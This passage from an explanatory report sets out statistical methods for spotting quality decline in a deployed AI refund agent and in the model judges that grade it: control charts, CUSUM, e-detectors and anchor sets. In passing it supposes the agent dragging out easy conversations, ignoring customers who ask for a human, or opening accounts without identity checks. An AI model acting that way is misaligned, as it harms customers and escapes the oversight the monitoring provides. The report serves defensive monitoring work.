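Here N is the number of observations before the first alarm, and ∞ means that the change never happens. The false alarm rate is the reciprocal of the ARL, so an ARL of 400 days means one false alarm every 400 days on average. The second problem is the detection delay, averaged over random variation in the data. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay, so comparing two rules is fair only if their ARLs are similar.

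False alarms become more frequent as a company monitors more metrics. Ten independent charts that each average 400 days between false alarms would together produce one about every 40 days.

Repeating an ordinary significance test every day makes a false alarm likely. Suppose a retailer tests each day, at the 5% level, whether the number of failures in 100 conversations is too high for an 8% failure rate. The test raises an alarm at 14 or more failures, which an unchanged agent reaches on 2.8% of days. (The rate isn't exactly 5% because counts are whole numbers.) That risk is acceptable for a single test, but over 90 days the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.972⁹⁰, or about 92%.

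Testing all the conversations since release doesn't solve the problem, because each new test is another chance of a false alarm and a long good record hides a recent rise in failures. If the failure rate is 8% for 300 days and then 12% for ten days, the overall rate is 8.13%, well within the margin of error of 0.3 points around 8%.

### The Shewhart chart

The simplest tool designed for repeated checking is the control chart that Walter Shewhart developed for factories. It plots each day's count and raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. For *n* conversations a day and a baseline failure rate *p*₀, the upper limit is:

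np₀ + 3√(np₀(1 − p₀))

For the refund agent, this is 8 + 3 × 2.71, or 16.1, so the alarm goes off at 17 failures. An unchanged agent has 17 or more failures on 0.24% of days, which gives an ARL of 415 days. The ARL is an average, and the chance of a false alarm in the first 90 days is still about one in five.

If the failure rate jumps to 12%, the chance of 17 or more failures in a day rises to 8.7%, so the alarm takes about 11 days (1/0.087) on average to go off. There is a 6% chance that it won't go off within 30 days.

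The chart is slow because it treats each day separately. If the agent failed exactly 12 conversations every day, the chart would never raise an alarm, even though two weeks of such days would be very strong evidence of a change. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) notes that Shewhart charts are insensitive to small shifts, but that companies have kept using them because they are easier to design and interpret than the alternatives.

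### CUSUM

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one observation to the next. It keeps a running score that goes up after each failure, goes down slightly after each pass, and never falls below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + sₙ)

The step sₙ is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability at a failure rate of 12% to its probability at 8%. A failure adds ln(0.12/0.08), or 0.405, and a pass adds ln(0.88/0.92), or −0.044. One failure followed by nine passes therefore leaves the score almost where it started. A day with 12 failures raises the score by 0.95, and a day with 8 lowers it by 0.85 unless the score reaches zero.

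With an alarm threshold of 6 and an update after every conversation, the CUSUM detects a jump to 12% in about 5.4 days on average, roughly twice as fast as the daily chart. Its ARL is about 550 days, so it also has slightly fewer false alarms. If the retailer updates the score only once a day, the delay grows to about 7 days, but false alarms become rarer.

Raising the threshold is worthwhile because each extra point adds about a day to the detection delay but multiplies the average run length (ARL), the average time before a false alarm, by almost three. At a threshold of 7, the delay is about 6.5 days and the ARL is about 1,500 days.

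Shin and colleagues explain that when the failure rates before and after the change are both known, no method with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. In practice, nobody knows how bad the agent will become, so the table shows how both charts perform at other failure rates, with the CUSUM still tuned to 12%.

| True failure rate | Average days to an alarm, daily chart | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM |
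|---|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 415 | 550 |
| 9% | 128 | 69 |
| 10% | 49 | 19 |
| 11% | 22 | 9 |
| 12% | 11.4 | 5.4 |

The difference can be larger with real data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares the two kinds of chart on records of escalator faults and repairs. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM chart would have raised an alarm even with its ARL set at about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart raised no alarm, even with its ARL set at 50.

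A slow decline is harder to detect than a jump. Suppose the refund agent's failure rate climbs steadily from 8% to 12% over four months. On average, the daily chart raises its first alarm on about day 67, when the rate has reached 10.2%, and the CUSUM raises its first on about day 50, when the rate is 9.7%. The CUSUM's lead is proportionally smaller than it was for the jump because its score tends to fall back towards zero until the failure rate passes 9.9%. With 10,000 requests a month, the agent will have produced about 140 more failures than an unchanged agent by day 50, and about 250 more by day 67.

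The retailer could tune the CUSUM to detect a rise to 10%, so the score would start to climb at about 9%. But Bourazas (2026) warns in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, that a chart tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones. Running one CUSUM for each size of change avoids this trade-off, but it causes more false alarms or requires higher thresholds.

### Betting that something has changed

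CUSUM can also be described as a gamble, which leads to methods with stronger guarantees. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on every graded conversation. A failure multiplies the money by 1.5 and a pass multiplies it by 0.957, the same two likelihood ratios as before without the logarithm. If the failure rate is 8%, the average multiplier is:

0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 = 1

The game is fair, so the gambler can't expect to profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. If the failure rate rises to 12%, the average multiplier is 1.022, and the money tends to grow. A large fortune is therefore evidence that something has changed.

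Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-process. An e-process is any quantity that never goes below zero and, as long as nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For example, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 in a fair game is at most 5%. The retailer could check the total every day for years and the chance of a false alarm would stay within 5%, which is not true of the daily significance test.

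But a gambler who starts betting at release loses nearly everything while the agent is still working normally. After 30 days at an 8% failure rate, £1 typically shrinks to about a hundred-billionth of a pound. If the rate then jumped to 12%, the gambler would need about 27 days to get back to £1.

E-detectors solve this by starting a new £1 bet at every conversation. Shin and colleagues describe two ways to combine the bets, where Lₙ is the multiplier for conversation n:

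- The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up all the bets: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).
- The CUSUM version keeps only the most successful bet: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

If nothing has changed, the expected total is at most the money put in, which is £1 per conversation. So if the alarm goes off when the total reaches £55,000, a false alarm takes at least 55,000 conversations on average, or 550 days of grading. With that threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts version detects a jump to 12% in about six days, only slightly later than the CUSUM.

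The Shiryaev–Roberts version takes about half a day longer, but its guarantee needs no simulation and no stable failure rate before the change. The guarantee holds as long as the chance that the next conversation fails, given everything so far, never exceeds 8%. The same guarantee is much too pessimistic for the CUSUM version. A threshold of 6 on the logarithmic scale corresponds to £403, which guarantees an ARL of only 403 conversations, or about four days, although the refund agent's true ARL is 550 days. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when a company lacks the data to work out a tighter threshold.

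One test of e-detectors used eight seasons of basketball scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers. The only assumption was that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points, and the goal was to detect a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to better than +1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods with a proven ARL for many problems in which the distribution of the data is unknown.

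A company might prefer to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, using Ville's inequality, instead of controlling the average time between false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the detection delay. Shin and colleagues add that the delay is typically longer when the change comes later. For an agent that should run for years, occasional false alarms seem better than slower detection.

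### Wrong baselines and related conversations

All the delays and ARLs for the refund agent depend on the 8% baseline. If the retailer estimated it from a single week of grading, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. If the true rate at release was 9%, the CUSUM will raise an alarm about every 69 days even if the agent has not declined. If it was 10%, the alarms will come about every 19 days. Grading a few thousand conversations soon after release would prevent many of these false alarms.

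The calculations for the two charts also assume that conversations fail independently. Suppose the 100 daily conversations come in 20 groups of five, each about a single faulty product, and the conversations in a group either all pass or all fail. The average failure rate is still 8%, but an unchanged agent now has 17 or more failures on about 7% of days, so the daily chart's ARL falls from 415 days to 14. The e-detector's guarantee no longer holds either, because after one failure in a group, the chance that the next conversation fails is far above 8%.

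*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that such dependence is normal in deployed systems because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback, and each message depends on the conversation so far. It therefore recommends treating whole interactions, rather than single answers, as the unit of analysis. The retailer already does this by giving each conversation one verdict. The retailer can also reduce the remaining dependence by choosing conversations at random from the whole day and counting those about the same incident as one observation.

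### Learning what to watch

A chart of failures can detect only failures that the rubric covers. If the agent starts to sound impatient and no criterion mentions impatience, the failure rate won't rise. A broad measure that tracks all of the agent's behavior at once, however, responds only weakly to any one change.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler decide what to bet on as the data arrive. Before each new observation, a program looks at the earlier ones, guesses when and how they changed, and chooses a scoring function that should give higher scores after the change. The bet's return is the new observation's score minus the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample collected before monitoring began:

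Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × (1 + λrₙ)

Here rₙ is the return and λ, which the researchers set at 0.5, controls the size of the bet. Suppose the program tests for impatience and gives a new conversation a score of 0.8, while the calibration conversations average 0.5. The return is 0.3, so the money grows by 15%. If the new conversation scores 0.4, the money shrinks by 5%.

The program can change its guess at any time without making the game unfair, as long as it chooses its scoring function before seeing the next observation and without using the calibration set. Because the calibration average is only an estimate, the guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. In simulations, 30 calibration observations were usually enough to keep the ARL at or above its target. With ten, the ARL fell short of a target of 10,000.

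The researchers tried several ways of choosing the scoring function. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image. In another, a program extracted key phrases, grouped them into topics and found which topics had become more or less common, and GPT-4.1 mini then proposed yes-or-no questions. An ensemble combined the two methods.

| Data | Change | Fastest methods |
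|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Proposed questions, then the ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | The ensemble, then proposed questions |
| Clinical notes | A software update changed the drafts | The ensemble and embeddings |

The clinical notes came from a rheumatology department where an AI scribe drafts notes and clinicians correct them. The researchers compared notes from the 60 days before and after a known update. At the same false-alarm setting, all the adaptive methods detected the change substantially sooner than monitors that used a measure fixed in advance.

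A fixed monitor may work poorly even if its designer knows what will change. For the restaurant reviews, the researchers gave one fixed monitor a written description of the true change, but it was still slow to detect it. The question the model wrote, which was whether the review mentions the restaurant's ambiance or atmosphere, worked much better.

The proposed questions also gave staff leads to investigate. In one set of clinical notes, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60% after the update. The alarm had correctly detected a change, but many rheumatologists considered the update an improvement.

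The method's guarantee assumes that observations are independent, that the calibration set represents the period before the change, and that the model answering the questions stays the same. The method beat fixed monitors in all these tests, but each test involved an abrupt change. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how quickly the method would detect a decline spread over months.

### Fixed and moving baselines

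So far the baseline has been the failure rate at release. But some agents are supposed to change after release, and a fixed baseline then triggers alarms when they improve. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that answered questions from stored notes and learned from one another. The right answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced their old notes fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, while agents that updated their notes did much better.

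The researchers then applied a Shewhart chart to a summary of how the learning agents answered. With limits fixed during an early period, the chart raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only updating their answers as the facts changed. With limits based on the latest 200 observations, most results stayed within them.

A moving baseline has the opposite weakness. The chart can detect a sudden change only until the window has filled with observations from after the change. The new behaviour then counts as normal, and alarms are no more likely than they were before the change. If the decline is slow enough, the baseline moves with it and the chart may never give a clear signal. Helm and colleagues explain that a CUSUM measured against a moving baseline has the same problem, though it retains some evidence from when the change entered the window.

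Suppose the retailer compares each day of the refund agent's slow decline with the average of the previous 30 days. When the true failure rate reaches 12%, that average is about 11.5%, and the three-sigma limit has risen from 16 to 21. The chart raises an alarm on fewer than 1% of days, compared with 8.7% with the fixed baseline.

Helm and colleagues conclude that a single control chart is not enough. Using a fixed and a moving baseline together is a practical answer because the two tend to fail in different situations, though Helm and colleagues don't test this combination.

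| | No alarm against the last 30 days | Alarm against the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm against release | Carry on | Look for a recent change, even if the agent is still within the accepted level |
| Alarm against release | Look for a slow decline, or a change that people have already accepted | Look for a recent change large enough to breach the accepted level |

For example, suppose the agent has improved to a 4% failure rate and then suddenly returns to 8%. The fixed chart shows nothing unusual, but the moving chart may flag the increase. Running both charts produces more false alarms, up to about twice as many if each keeps its original threshold.

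The fixed baseline should only be changed deliberately. For example, if the retailer introduces a new returns policy and the groups accept the agent's behaviour under it, staff can record a new baseline with the date and the reason. Updating the baseline automatically every quarter would turn it into a slow-moving one.

### When the outcome arrives late

The daily failure rate depends on what graders can see in a conversation, but some mistakes become apparent only later. A refund may look correct until the returned parcel turns out to be empty, and a customer whom the agent wrongly refused may complain weeks later or shop elsewhere without complaining.

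If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, a CUSUM that would otherwise detect a decline in 5.4 days takes about 35. Recent weeks will also look better than they are, because staff have found fewer of the mistakes made in them. Suppose staff normally find 60% of wrongful refunds within 30 days. If they have found 12 among the refunds made 30 days ago, the retailer should expect a final total of about 20.

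*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period and lists seven kinds of proxy that can be measured during it. The study concerns systems that assess risks such as fraud, but each kind of proxy has a counterpart in the invented refund case.

| Kind of proxy | In the invented refund case |
|---|---|
| Changes in the system's scores | The model judge's scores fall |
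| Changes in the inputs | More claims concern electrical goods |
| Uncertainty | The agent more often searches again before deciding |
| Disagreement between models | A second model would more often decide differently |
| Operational signals | More handovers, repeat contacts or corrections by employees |
| Estimates from incomplete outcomes | The expected final number of wrongful refunds |
| Automatic substitutes for the outcome | A warehouse scan of the returned parcel |

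Solozobov tried three of these on about 590,000 transactions, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected every change that affected the inputs, but none where the inputs looked the same and the right decision had changed. The retailer would face this second kind of change if fraudsters began to return empty boxes while telling the same stories as honest customers. The requests and the agent's behaviour would look normal, so only warehouse staff would notice the fraud.

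Software can record tool-use patterns for every conversation. The retailer could track the number of searches per claim, the order of tool calls, and the share of refunds just under the £100 limit. With about 333 requests a day instead of 100 graded ones, a CUSUM could detect a rise from 8% to 12% in one of these measures in about two days, with false alarms as rare as before. But like Rath's Agent Stability Index, these measures register any change in behaviour, whether it is an improvement or a decline.

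Changes in handovers to people are also hard to interpret. Handovers may rise because the agent is struggling with more claims, and they may fall because it has improved or because it has started to ignore customers who ask for an employee. The retailer should watch for changes in both directions and read some of the conversations when one occurs. Xie also suggests monitoring how often people correct the system. Corrections are closer to a judgement of quality, but tired or trusting employees may make fewer of them even when the agent makes as many mistakes.

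Some methods can also give a warning before a single run ends. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns a judge's scores for each step into an e-process that grows when the run resembles earlier failures. The method limits the share of successful runs it wrongly flags. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms for a similar purpose and needs only healthy runs to set them up. Both methods detect failures within one run, but a retailer could chart the daily share of flagged runs as another proxy.

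Even with these proxies, people still need to grade a random sample. If the retailer graded only suspicious conversations, its measured failure rate would depend on what it considered suspicious that month. It can use the random sample for the main chart and grade suspicious conversations separately.

Labels from a model judge can supplement a small sample of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model. In one test, a small model answered questions that became too hard for it partway through, and the combined labels significantly shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates of the error rate. Having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of anchor items provides a further check on the judge.

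Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review, a fallback system and suspending a feature. The right one depends on how much harm would result from acting on a false alarm and from delaying action on a real one. If refund handovers rise, the retailer can grade a few hundred more conversations before doing anything else. But the retailer should block the agent's access before investigating if it starts opening accounts without an identity check.

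## When a score falls, has the agent changed or the way it is judged?

Suppose the refund agent's failure rate rises from 8% to 11% over the autumn, by more than chance can explain. The agent may have become worse, but the rise could also come from harder customer requests, a change in the model judge, or stricter human graders.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse agent | Rerun the fixed refund cases, using code checks where possible | Cases that used to pass now fail |
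| Harder requests | Compare failure rates within each type of request | The rates are steady, but hard types are more common |
| Changed judge | Have the judge rescore old conversations that people have labelled | Its verdicts on them have changed |
| Changed human standards | Have graders regrade old conversations without seeing the first grades | They fail conversations they used to pass |

The retailer should check the grading first, because the comparison of request types depends on it. Reading some of the failed traces is a quick way to start. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score was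 95%.

### Harder requests

Suppose the retailer sorts requests into simple and complex ones, and the agent fails 5% of the simple ones and 20% of the complex ones. At release, 80% of requests are simple, so the overall failure rate is:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 8%

By the autumn, only 60% are simple:

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 20% = 11%

The agent handles each type exactly as well as before. To test for this, the retailer can reweight the results by averaging the autumn failure rates for each type, weighted by the mix at release. The result is 8% again, so the change in mix explains the whole rise.

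The agent and the mix of requests can also change together. If the failure rate on complex requests rises from 20% to 25% as well, the overall rate rises from 8% to 13%. How much of that rise is due to each cause depends on which is counted first. If the mix is counted first, it adds 3 points and the agent adds 2. If the agent is counted first, it adds 1 point and the mix adds 4. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. By that method, the mix accounts for 3.5 points and the agent for 1.5. A simpler option for the retailer is to report the rise from 20% to 25% on complex requests, which doesn't depend on the order.

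Reweighting can't handle a type of request that didn't exist at release. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's performance in two settings only on the kinds of input that appear in both, and attributes the rest of the difference to the inputs. So if the retailer starts selling sofas, it should report sofa disputes separately. More detailed methods can estimate the effect of each variable, but *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) warns that many need strong assumptions, such as that the causal structure is known.

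The request types should depend on things the agent can't influence, such as the product and the number of days since delivery. Suppose "complex" means a conversation of more than ten messages. If the agent starts to drag out easy conversations, simple requests will be counted as complex, and the agent's decline will look like a shift toward harder requests.

Requests of the same type can also become harder. To check, the retailer can replay a sample of autumn requests through the version of the agent it originally released, if that version still runs. If the old version fails them as often as the current one does, the requests have probably become harder.

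The mix of tasks in a live service can change quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. An influx of novices could therefore lower the average even if the agent stayed the same. In sessions that produced code, however, success rates rose over the seven months.

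### A changed model judge

A judge that began to fail one in every 30 good conversations would also raise the failure rate from 8% to about 11%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that a new judge's accuracy alone doesn't show why a score changed. The judge may be more capable or have different biases, or the software that reads its verdicts may be at fault. In one of their experiments, the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of a large change in accuracy was real.

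A new version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the last. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, and all five version changes in the study shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. All 12 models had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, so a company that checked only correlation could miss such a shift.

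An average can also hide a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on the same research proposals and found three kinds of change, each needing a different response.

| What changed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate |
| Order of the items | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the items, or keep the old judge |
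| Ability to tell items apart | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Gemma's average moved little because the two shifts partly cancelled each other out. Mistral's written comments still differed from one proposal to the next, so someone reading only the comments would have missed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial calls on a varied set of anchor items before a new judge scores anything important. They have tested the thresholds for this check on only two further pairs of models.

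### An anchor set with its own alarm

A trial before the switch does not help if the provider changes the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method that keeps checking the judge during monitoring. The main monitor tracks the system's scores, which come from a cheap judge that scores every item and a stronger judge that scores a sample, and it raises an alarm when there is enough evidence of a fall. A second monitor watches the stronger judge for changes.

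The second monitor uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people label before monitoring starts and don't relabel afterwards. The judge first scores every anchor to establish its usual gap from the human labels. Then, after every fifth item in the live stream, a program picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The agent can't affect these results, because neither the anchors nor their labels depend on what the agent does now.

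All scores run from 0 to 1. For each rescored anchor, the program calculates:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means that the judge and the human label agree. An e-process, the kind of running bet used earlier to detect a decline, then bets that the judge has become stricter. Each anchor multiplies the money by:

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

Here g₀ is the average of g at the start and λ is the size of the bet. Another e-process, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

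Suppose the judge used to score anchors 0.02 above the human labels, so g₀ is 0.51. After an update it scores them 0.13 below, so g is 0.435. With λ = 1, the money grows by 7.5% per anchor. If every anchor showed the same gap, £1 would pass £100 after 64 anchors, or 320 live items. Li's main test covers five qualities, with two directions for each, and setting the alarm at £100 keeps the chance of the anchors ever raising a false alarm to at most 10%.

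A stricter judge also lowers the main scores, so the main alarm may go off first. The method therefore has a guard window, a number of further items to wait for before blaming the system. There are three possible verdicts:

- "None", if neither alarm goes off.
- "Judge", if the anchor alarm goes off alone, before the main alarm, or within the guard window after it.
- "System", if the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the window.

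With a window of 300 items and 100 graded conversations a day, the retailer would wait three days before blaming the agent. It can act at once on a failed code check, because no model judge is involved.

The verdict is "judge" even if both the judge and the agent have changed, because the main alarm was based on scores that are no longer trustworthy. Since the agent may also have changed, the retailer would have to recalibrate the judge and then check the agent again.

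Li tested the method on 1,498 AI answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings, and on 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. Each run used a stream of 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. The guard window was 300 items for the stricter instructions.

| What changed | Correct verdicts, answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
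| The system became worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| A newer model replaced the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge received stricter instructions | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The 60 out of 60 result shows that the method can detect a small change, but it is weak evidence that the method can tell a changed judge from a worse system. The newer judge was more lenient, and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so it was unlikely to flag the system. A more lenient judge can instead hide a real decline by raising scores. The stricter instructions were a better test. In half of those 120 runs, the system also became worse, and "judge" still counted as the correct verdict.

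The results depend on having enough anchors and waiting long enough. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 runs with stricter instructions, compared with 10 for a window of 300. In another test, Li artificially shifted the judge's scores, reduced the anchor set from 200 items to 50, and rescored one anchor after every 20 live items. The method then attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

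Li also tried a rolling z-test, which repeatedly checks whether the recent gap between the judge and the human labels differs significantly from its starting level. It raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged answer streams and 67% of unchanged summary streams. Like the daily significance test on the refund agent's failures, it was repeated many times without correcting for the number of checks.

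Li used only scored texts, not live agent traces, and introduced the changes deliberately. A refund conversation with several tool calls gives a judge more to misread than a single answer does. The retailer's anchors should therefore be complete stored traces, including some long ones. Even then, an unchanged judge may misread the conversations of an agent that has changed, for example by passing longer but emptier explanations. The anchors can't reveal that, so the retailer still needs its random human audits.

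### Declines in one topic

A monitor that averages across topics can miss a decline in one of them. Li's main monitor has a separate e-process for each combination of topic and quality. When Li introduced a mild decline in only one topic, a monitor that pooled the topics never raised an alarm, whether the stronger judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. The separate monitors detected the decline at all three sampling rates.

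The good results on other topics had diluted the bad ones. Suppose a tenth of refund requests concern electrical goods, and the failure rate on these doubles from 8% to 16%. The overall rate rises only to 8.8%, which the retailer's CUSUM would take more than two months to detect on average. A separate chart for electrical goods would show the rise more clearly, but it would have only about ten graded conversations a day, and every extra chart adds false alarms. The retailer could limit separate charts to types of request that are common or costly to get wrong.

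Li's anchor set has the same weakness because it pools all topics. If an update changes only how the judge treats electrical goods, the anchor alarm may not go off.

### Changed human standards

People can revise their criteria within a single grading session, and their standards may also shift over weeks or months. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written control idea, which was the same both times. They weren't told that an idea would be repeated.

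On average, the control idea's rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be chance. The study is stronger evidence that individual raters are inconsistent than that the average rose. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that their view had changed.

Between the waves, the researchers fitted a model judge to the first ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second wave. Participants rated these ideas 0.29 points higher than the first set. After the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating of the control idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The adjusted estimate shows no improvement, but the interval is wide and doesn't rule out a modest one.

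*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a shared shift. It studied people's votes on pairs of answers from models that hadn't changed. For 17 of 18 models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly, and the average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. Anyone tracking only one of those 17 would have concluded that it was getting worse. For each model, the researchers then subtracted the monthly change in that share among pairs that didn't include it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. This correction removes anything that affects all the models alike, so it works whether voters have become stricter or their questions harder.

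A change of graders can have the same effect as a change in standards. Suppose two people each grade half of the refund conversations, and one fails 6% while the other fails 10%. If the first leaves and a replacement fails 12%, the overall failure rate goes from 8% to 11%. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving part of every batch to two graders and estimating the differences between graders before interpreting any trend. It treats each version of a model judge as another grader. It also found that graders differed mainly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on events, such as whether a video froze. This is another reason to have graders answer "Did the agent ask what happened?" rather than "Was the agent fair?"

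Overlapping graders won't reveal a shift they all share. To detect one, the retailer can mix old conversations into the daily batches and hide the original grades. Suppose it regrades 200 randomly chosen conversations, 16 of which originally failed. Graders now fail 14 that used to pass and pass 4 that used to fail, so the failure rate on the same conversations has risen from 8% to 13%. By the same test as for the fixed refund cases, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. Random selection matters because, if the retailer regraded only conversations that had passed, inconsistent grading alone would turn some into failures and make the graders look stricter.

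### Repair, recalibrate or reopen the agreement

If the grading has stayed consistent and the agent now fails unchanged test cases it used to pass, the retailer should repair the agent. The retailer can go back to an earlier version while looking for the cause in the instructions, tools, memory or model.

If only the judge has changed, the agent needs no repair. The retailer recalibrates or replaces the judge and corrects the scores recorded since the change. Editing the agent's instructions to satisfy the changed judge would be a mistake, because it could make a good agent worse.

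It is less clear what to do when a score falls because requests have become harder. The agent is as good as it was, but more customers are getting a bad result, and the cost of wrongful refunds may exceed what finance accepted. The groups could send more complex claims to employees, pay for a better agent or accept a higher failure rate. They should reopen the agreement if the scenario no longer covers what customers ask for. For example, if the retailer starts selling second-hand goods, someone has to decide what counts as a fault in a used kettle.

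If stricter graders are overreacting to a recent fraud, the retailer can go back over the original examples with them. If they have noticed something the agreement missed, such as a new trick with empty parcels, the groups should decide whether to adopt the stricter standard and write it into the criterion.

Before reopening the agreement, the groups should ask for evidence that the requests or the business have changed, so that they don't relax a minimum just because the agent struggles to meet it.

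### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Evaluators should store each grade with the version of the criterion, the judge's model and instructions, and the name or code of any human grader. Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how often the software couldn't read a verdict and what it did in those cases.

When the wording of a criterion changes, the retailer can grade one random sample under both versions. Suppose 40 of 500 conversations fail under version 1 and 55 fail under version 2. The new wording has raised the failure rate from 8% to 11%, so the retailer marks a break on the chart and starts a new baseline at 11%. If the failure rate is 13% in a later month, the retailer has to explain an increase of 2 points, not 5.

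The same approach works for a new judge. Sunkavalli calculated that calibrating Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-scored essays would reduce the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of cases. Rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

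Calibration corrects averages much better than individual verdicts. After calibration, one of the strictest judges still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600. Zhang and Yang found that a single formula for converting old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. The retailer can therefore adjust last year's failure rate for a new judge, but it shouldn't use the adjustment to decide whether a particular customer was treated badly.

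The old judge may not be available for a comparison. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study when the provider restricted the model because it was old. The retailer should run both judges on the same conversations while both are available, and keep old traces for as long as privacy rules allow so that a new judge can rescore them.

Small errors also add up over a chain of comparisons. If each comparison has a margin of error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the margin over three comparisons is about 3.5 points. Rescoring the sample from release with each new judge avoids the chain.

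Li points out that human labels go out of date when the standard behind them changes, and recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. When the retailer does this, it should keep the old labels with the old version of the criterion and measure the judge's usual gap again. It shouldn't relabel the anchors in the same week as it changes the judge, or it won't know which change moved the gap.

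## What do organisations monitor, and what must they monitor by law?

A chart of the refund agent's failures is useful only if someone with the authority to act reads it. Published accounts suggest that companies often first learn of problems from their customers. User complaints prompted both Anthropic's 2025 investigation of Claude's faults and OpenAI's investigation of Codex.

### What companies watch

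Companies draw on several kinds of evidence, and each has gaps.

| Practice | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traces | The step at which a run went wrong | Actions that the log doesn't cover |
| Grading a sample | The overall failure rate | Rare breaches outside the sample |
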